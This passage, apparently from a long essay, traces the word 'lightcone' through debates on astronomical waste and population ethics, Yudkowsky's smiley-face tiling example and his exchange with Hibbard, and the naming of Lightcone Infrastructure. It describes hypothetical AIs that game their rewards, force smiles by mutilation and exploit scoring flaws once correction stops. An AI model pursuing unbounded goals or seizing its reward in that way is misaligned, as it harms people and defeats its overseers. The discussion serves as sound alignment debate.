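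Defenders of the astronomical waste argument can avoid fanaticism when they apply it to humanity as a whole, if the risk this century and the chance of lasting safety are both several per cent. Fanaticism is harder to avoid in an individual's decisions. A donor to AI safety research might change the probability of survival by one part in a billion or less, so the case for the donation still depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives.

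### Whether more lives mean more value

Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person is morally neutral. Thorstad observes that this view, unlike many other objections, may withstand even astronomical numbers. If one extra life adds no value, 10³⁸ extra lives add none either. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, and the person-affecting reasoning in Bostrom's two papers would still apply, but empty galaxies would not be a loss in themselves.

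Most people, however, think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would contain only suffering, so defenders of neutrality have to explain why misery counts against creating a person while happiness doesn't count in favour.

Others accept that future lives matter but doubt that they would be good on balance. A settled universe could contain suffering on the same scale as happiness, and if the suffering outweighed the happiness, spreading further would make things worse. MacAskill takes this possibility seriously and tentatively estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness. But he expects future people to miss chances to do good more often than they create bad things, so he leans towards work on improving good futures.

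He also recommends accounting for moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks neutrality is probably right might still give some weight to the view that every happy life adds value. But if they simply multiply that weight by 10³⁸ lives per century, the less likely view will nearly always outweigh the more likely one, and critics of fanaticism reject this kind of reasoning.

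## How the word is used: arguments about AI, jokes and the name of an organisation

The word's history in writing is easiest to trace through an example about smiley faces. Since 2004 Yudkowsky has warned that an AI with the goal of making people smile might fill space with tiny pictures of smiles. The example first referred to the solar system, but by 2011 it referred to the future light cone of Earth.

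Dated texts like these prove that somebody had used a phrase by a certain day, but not who used it first, how common it was or, in many cases, whether the writer was joking. LessWrong keeps its old essays and comments online, while spoken conversation goes unrecorded and people can delete their Twitter posts, so the surviving record probably makes the community look more earnest than it is.

### From the solar system to the light cone

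Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave examples of goals that sound harmless but end badly. An AI that learned to make humans smile might acquire a goal it could satisfy "by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces". An AI whose users press a reward button when they are pleased with it might tile the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward. He also imagined Fred, a hunter-gatherer who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but still wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

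A few years later, Yudkowsky wrote about an AI filling a galaxy. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he recalls telling the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that Hibbard's design for a friendly AI would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He had originally asked, in a chapter for a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

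In 2011 he retold the exchange in the paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. In this version, he had suggested to Hibbard that the AI would "tile the future light-cone of Earth with tiny molecular smiley-faces", though the question Hibbard had actually been answering was about the galaxy.

Nothing else in the example changed. A solar system or a galaxy would be an arbitrary place for such an AI to stop, but it physically can't go past the edge of the light cone. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so the new wording made the imagined loss 20 billion times larger without adding a step to the argument. Yudkowsky also specified the light cone "of Earth", as a physicist might. People who now say "the lightcone" usually leave that out.

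### Why a simple goal would fill everything

To "tile" the universe is to fill it with copies of one small object, the way tiles cover a floor. An AI would do this only if its goal had certain features. Suppose it scores one point for every smile in existence, with no upper limit, and a picture of a smile counts. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a molecular smiley takes a million atoms, the matter in one person would make 7 × 10²¹ smileys, while the person can produce only one smile at a time. Once the AI has found the object that counts and needs the fewest atoms, using any atom for something else lowers its score, so it makes identical copies everywhere it can reach.

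Such an AI need not be hostile to people. Yudkowsky made this point in economic terms in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered one by one. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could turn your atoms into more of them, he argued, so sparing you has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

The reward button example shows that the goal doesn't have to involve counting objects. Larger numbers take more memory to write down, so an AI whose goal is to keep raising its total forever also has a use for unlimited matter. An AI whose goal is to get one smile from each of its programmers this afternoon would have little use for other planets. The case for expecting tiling therefore depends on whether real AI systems will have goals with no upper limit, which the example assumes.

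### Hibbard's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Hibbard had proposed his design in 2001. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more complex machines as basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it.

Hibbard thought the smiley-face example was unfair, and in *Reply to AIRisk* he accused Yudkowsky of being "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth". He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions better than humans do, and that nothing able to tile a galaxy with smileys would mistake one for a human face. In a further exchange he asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that the machine would fail to be intelligent or fail to be friendly.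 Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a primitive neural network that failed because it was stupid, but the AI in the smiley-face example was supposed to be brilliant at everything else.

The primitive network comes from a story that Yudkowsky admits may not be true. In the story, US Army researchers trained the network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

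Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling things apart with classifying them. A superintelligence would certainly notice that a molecular smiley differs from every smile it saw in training, but noticing the difference doesn't determine whether the smiley counts as a smile. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the smile of someone with a badly burned face also differs from the usual ones.

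He supported this with a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A rule for recognising smiles sorts each image into "smile" or "not a smile", so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so even after a million examples a vast number would still fit, and only some of those would count molecular smileys as smiles. The AI's choice among them depends on how it generalises. People reject the molecular smiley only because they already know what they want smiles for.

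In his other reply, Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that the AI learns a concept covering exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, "it would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. In 2004 Hibbard had amended his plan so that human expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

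This second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on the machine making a mistake about faces. It also answers Hibbard's question, since the failure would be one of friendliness.

### Now that models learn human concepts

On the matter of recognition, Hibbard's position looks much better than it did in 2008. A present-day language model can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not what anybody meant by making people happy. Yudkowsky had also mocked the idea of getting a machine to play chess by running a neural network over winning and losing games. DeepMind later trained a network on the similar problem of Go, using records of human games and then games against itself. Choosing its moves without any search, it won 85 per cent of its games against the strongest open-source Go program. (The full AlphaGo system did use search, and played better for it.)

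Around 2022, people on LessWrong argued at length over what such results meant for the smiley example. One participant said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected AI to become dangerous before it could learn anything as complicated as human values, and that this now looked wrong. Another replied that the point had always been that the AI would know what we want and not care. He remembered hearing this in conversation for years. His opponent answered that vague memories of conversations can't outweigh written evidence.

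The written evidence partly supports each side. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky called the real problem "one of communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". That claim about learning is hard to square with the idea that the only issue was ever whether an AI would care. Yet the passage about the ripped-off face in the same essay concerns an AI that has learned its concept perfectly. And in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a shortened version of the paper with the light-cone sentence, Yudkowsky recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values", so he can't have thought such learning impossible. The participant who stressed caring eventually allowed that the emphasis may have shifted between 2008 and 2013.

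The dispute has since moved from whether a model can describe human values to whether it will act on them once it has great power. Optimists think the simplest explanation for the apparently ethical behaviour of models such as GPT-4 is that their training generalised naturally, as it does for other abilities.

Pessimists answer that recognising something is easier than maximising it. A face classifier can be right about every photograph anyone has taken and still give its highest score to a strange pattern that nobody would call a face. An AI that searches hard for high scores will tend to find such patterns, particularly after people stop correcting it. Pessimists add that "good" is a harder concept than "smile", because people's values change when they reflect on them, and even a very clever human couldn't say where that process would end. The behaviour of current models is evidence about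 this, but not strong evidence, because none of them has had power on the scale of a galaxy.

### Seizing, filling and dominating

In several other arguments about the future, "the lightcone" follows a verb of conquest, as in "seize the lightcone", from the LessWrong comment about pausing AI. A sceptic of space travel, commenting on a popular rationalist blog, presented "fill the lightcone" as a slogan that futurists live by, and suspected that leaving the solar system might be impossible at any level of intelligence.

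One effective altruist thinks the field relies too much on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. According to a summary of the essay, the writer fears that a single set of values might "dominate the lightcone" and stop morality from developing further. Unlike in the smiley example, where the AI's goal is a mistake that no human would endorse, the AI here might do exactly what its owners intend, and the loss would come from letting a few people alive today decide what happens in every galaxy.

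The author proposes not building AI systems with expansive goals at all, meaning goals for which more territory is always better. Without such goals, an AI would have no motive to tile the universe with anything. This would also mean giving up on having an AI fill the galaxies with something good, which many people who talk about the lightcone hope for.

All these verbs imply that one party could control the whole region. That would be hard over distances too great for replies to return, although an AI that copied the same fixed goals into every probe might not need replies.

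### How the LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure

On 1 October 2021 the LessWrong team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure, after the hopeful version of this idea. Oliver Habryka had started the team in 2017 to revive the website, but it now had other projects, and only some of its members ran the site. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) explained that the old name had stopped making sense. He once told a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team's top priority for LessWrong should be. His colleagues laughed, and he decided that the name had to change. The team went through many rounds of suggestions, some from the language model GPT-3.

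For Habryka, the light cone stands for the "massive scale of opportunity" open to humanity. In his best case, people fill nearly all of it with flourishing life, whereas in Yudkowsky's example the same region is filled with smileys. Habryka put its size at billions of galaxies, billions of light years across, for some 10³⁶ years until the heat death of the universe. The distances agree with the cosmology, but the length of time is more rhetorical, since the last stars will burn out very early in that period.

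One reader thought the symbol resembled an hourglass, with time and galaxies slipping away. The past and future cones do meet at their tips, like the two halves of an hourglass, and galaxies do slip out of reach every year. Another reader had first taken "lightcone" to mean a siloed company, in which no branch can affect the others. That interpretation also roughly fits the physics, since two events outside each other's light cones can't affect each other.

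Another reader quoted Habryka's lines about billions of galaxies to criticise the salaries he was offering, which were about 30 per cent below what industry would pay. If those were the stakes, the reader said, it was unwise to be cheap about hiring. Someone replied that the job was like planting a hedge between two gardens, and that a landscaper who also wants the hedge shouldn't charge his neighbour the full rate.

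The new name makes the word harder to study, because "Lightcone" with a capital letter now often means an employer in Berkeley, California. A post from September 2022, for example, is titled "How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast". Counts of the word on LessWrong after 2021 will include many references to the organisation's business.

### Jokes

Jokes using the word usually pair the largest possible stake with something small, or treat galaxies as somebody's property. Few examples are both dated and attributed. The clearest come from LessWrong and from the organisation's own fundraising, so they are weak evidence of how people on TPOT use the word.

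In a comment under the 2021 announcement, a reader thanked the team for reviving the site and hoped for "many local LessWrongs all over the future lightcone". The phrase describes discussion groups in distant galaxies, though the reader probably meant the good wishes sincerely.

Other jokes depend on the double meaning that the name created. The title of a 2024 fundraising post by Lightcone Infrastructure began "The Lightcone is nothing without its people". It echoes "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which OpenAI employees posted on Twitter in November 2023 after the board dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. The line is a tribute to the organisation's staff, but if "Lightcone" is read as the region, it is close to Bostrom's argument, in which galaxies have value only if somebody lives in them. In December 2025 Habryka called another appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure "Toss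 a bitcoin to your Lightcone", after a song from the television series *The Witcher*. Read the same way, that title asks donors to give money to their own reachable universe.

One of these jokes is a dry footnote on Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page. It follows the line about reaching far into our future light cone, and adds that humanity's future could include even more than that, "depending on how the acausal trade stuff works out".

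Acausal trade is bargaining between parties that have no contact with each other. Suppose a civilisation far beyond our horizon wants whales to exist everywhere, and we want music to exist everywhere. No signal can pass between us. But if each side can work out what the other wants and how it reasons, we might protect whales because we expect them to compose music, and they might compose music because they expect us to protect whales. Each side would get some of what it values in a place it can never affect. Whether this could work is controversial. It requires very good predictions about strangers, and a theory of rational choice under which it makes sense to keep a bargain the other side can never check.

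The footnote is funny because a charity asking for money has fussily stopped to correct its estimate of the future from billions of galaxies to possibly more. But people in this community take acausal trade seriously, and some of them would make the correction in earnest. If they are right, humanity could bargain for some things outside its light cone, even though it cannot cause anything there.
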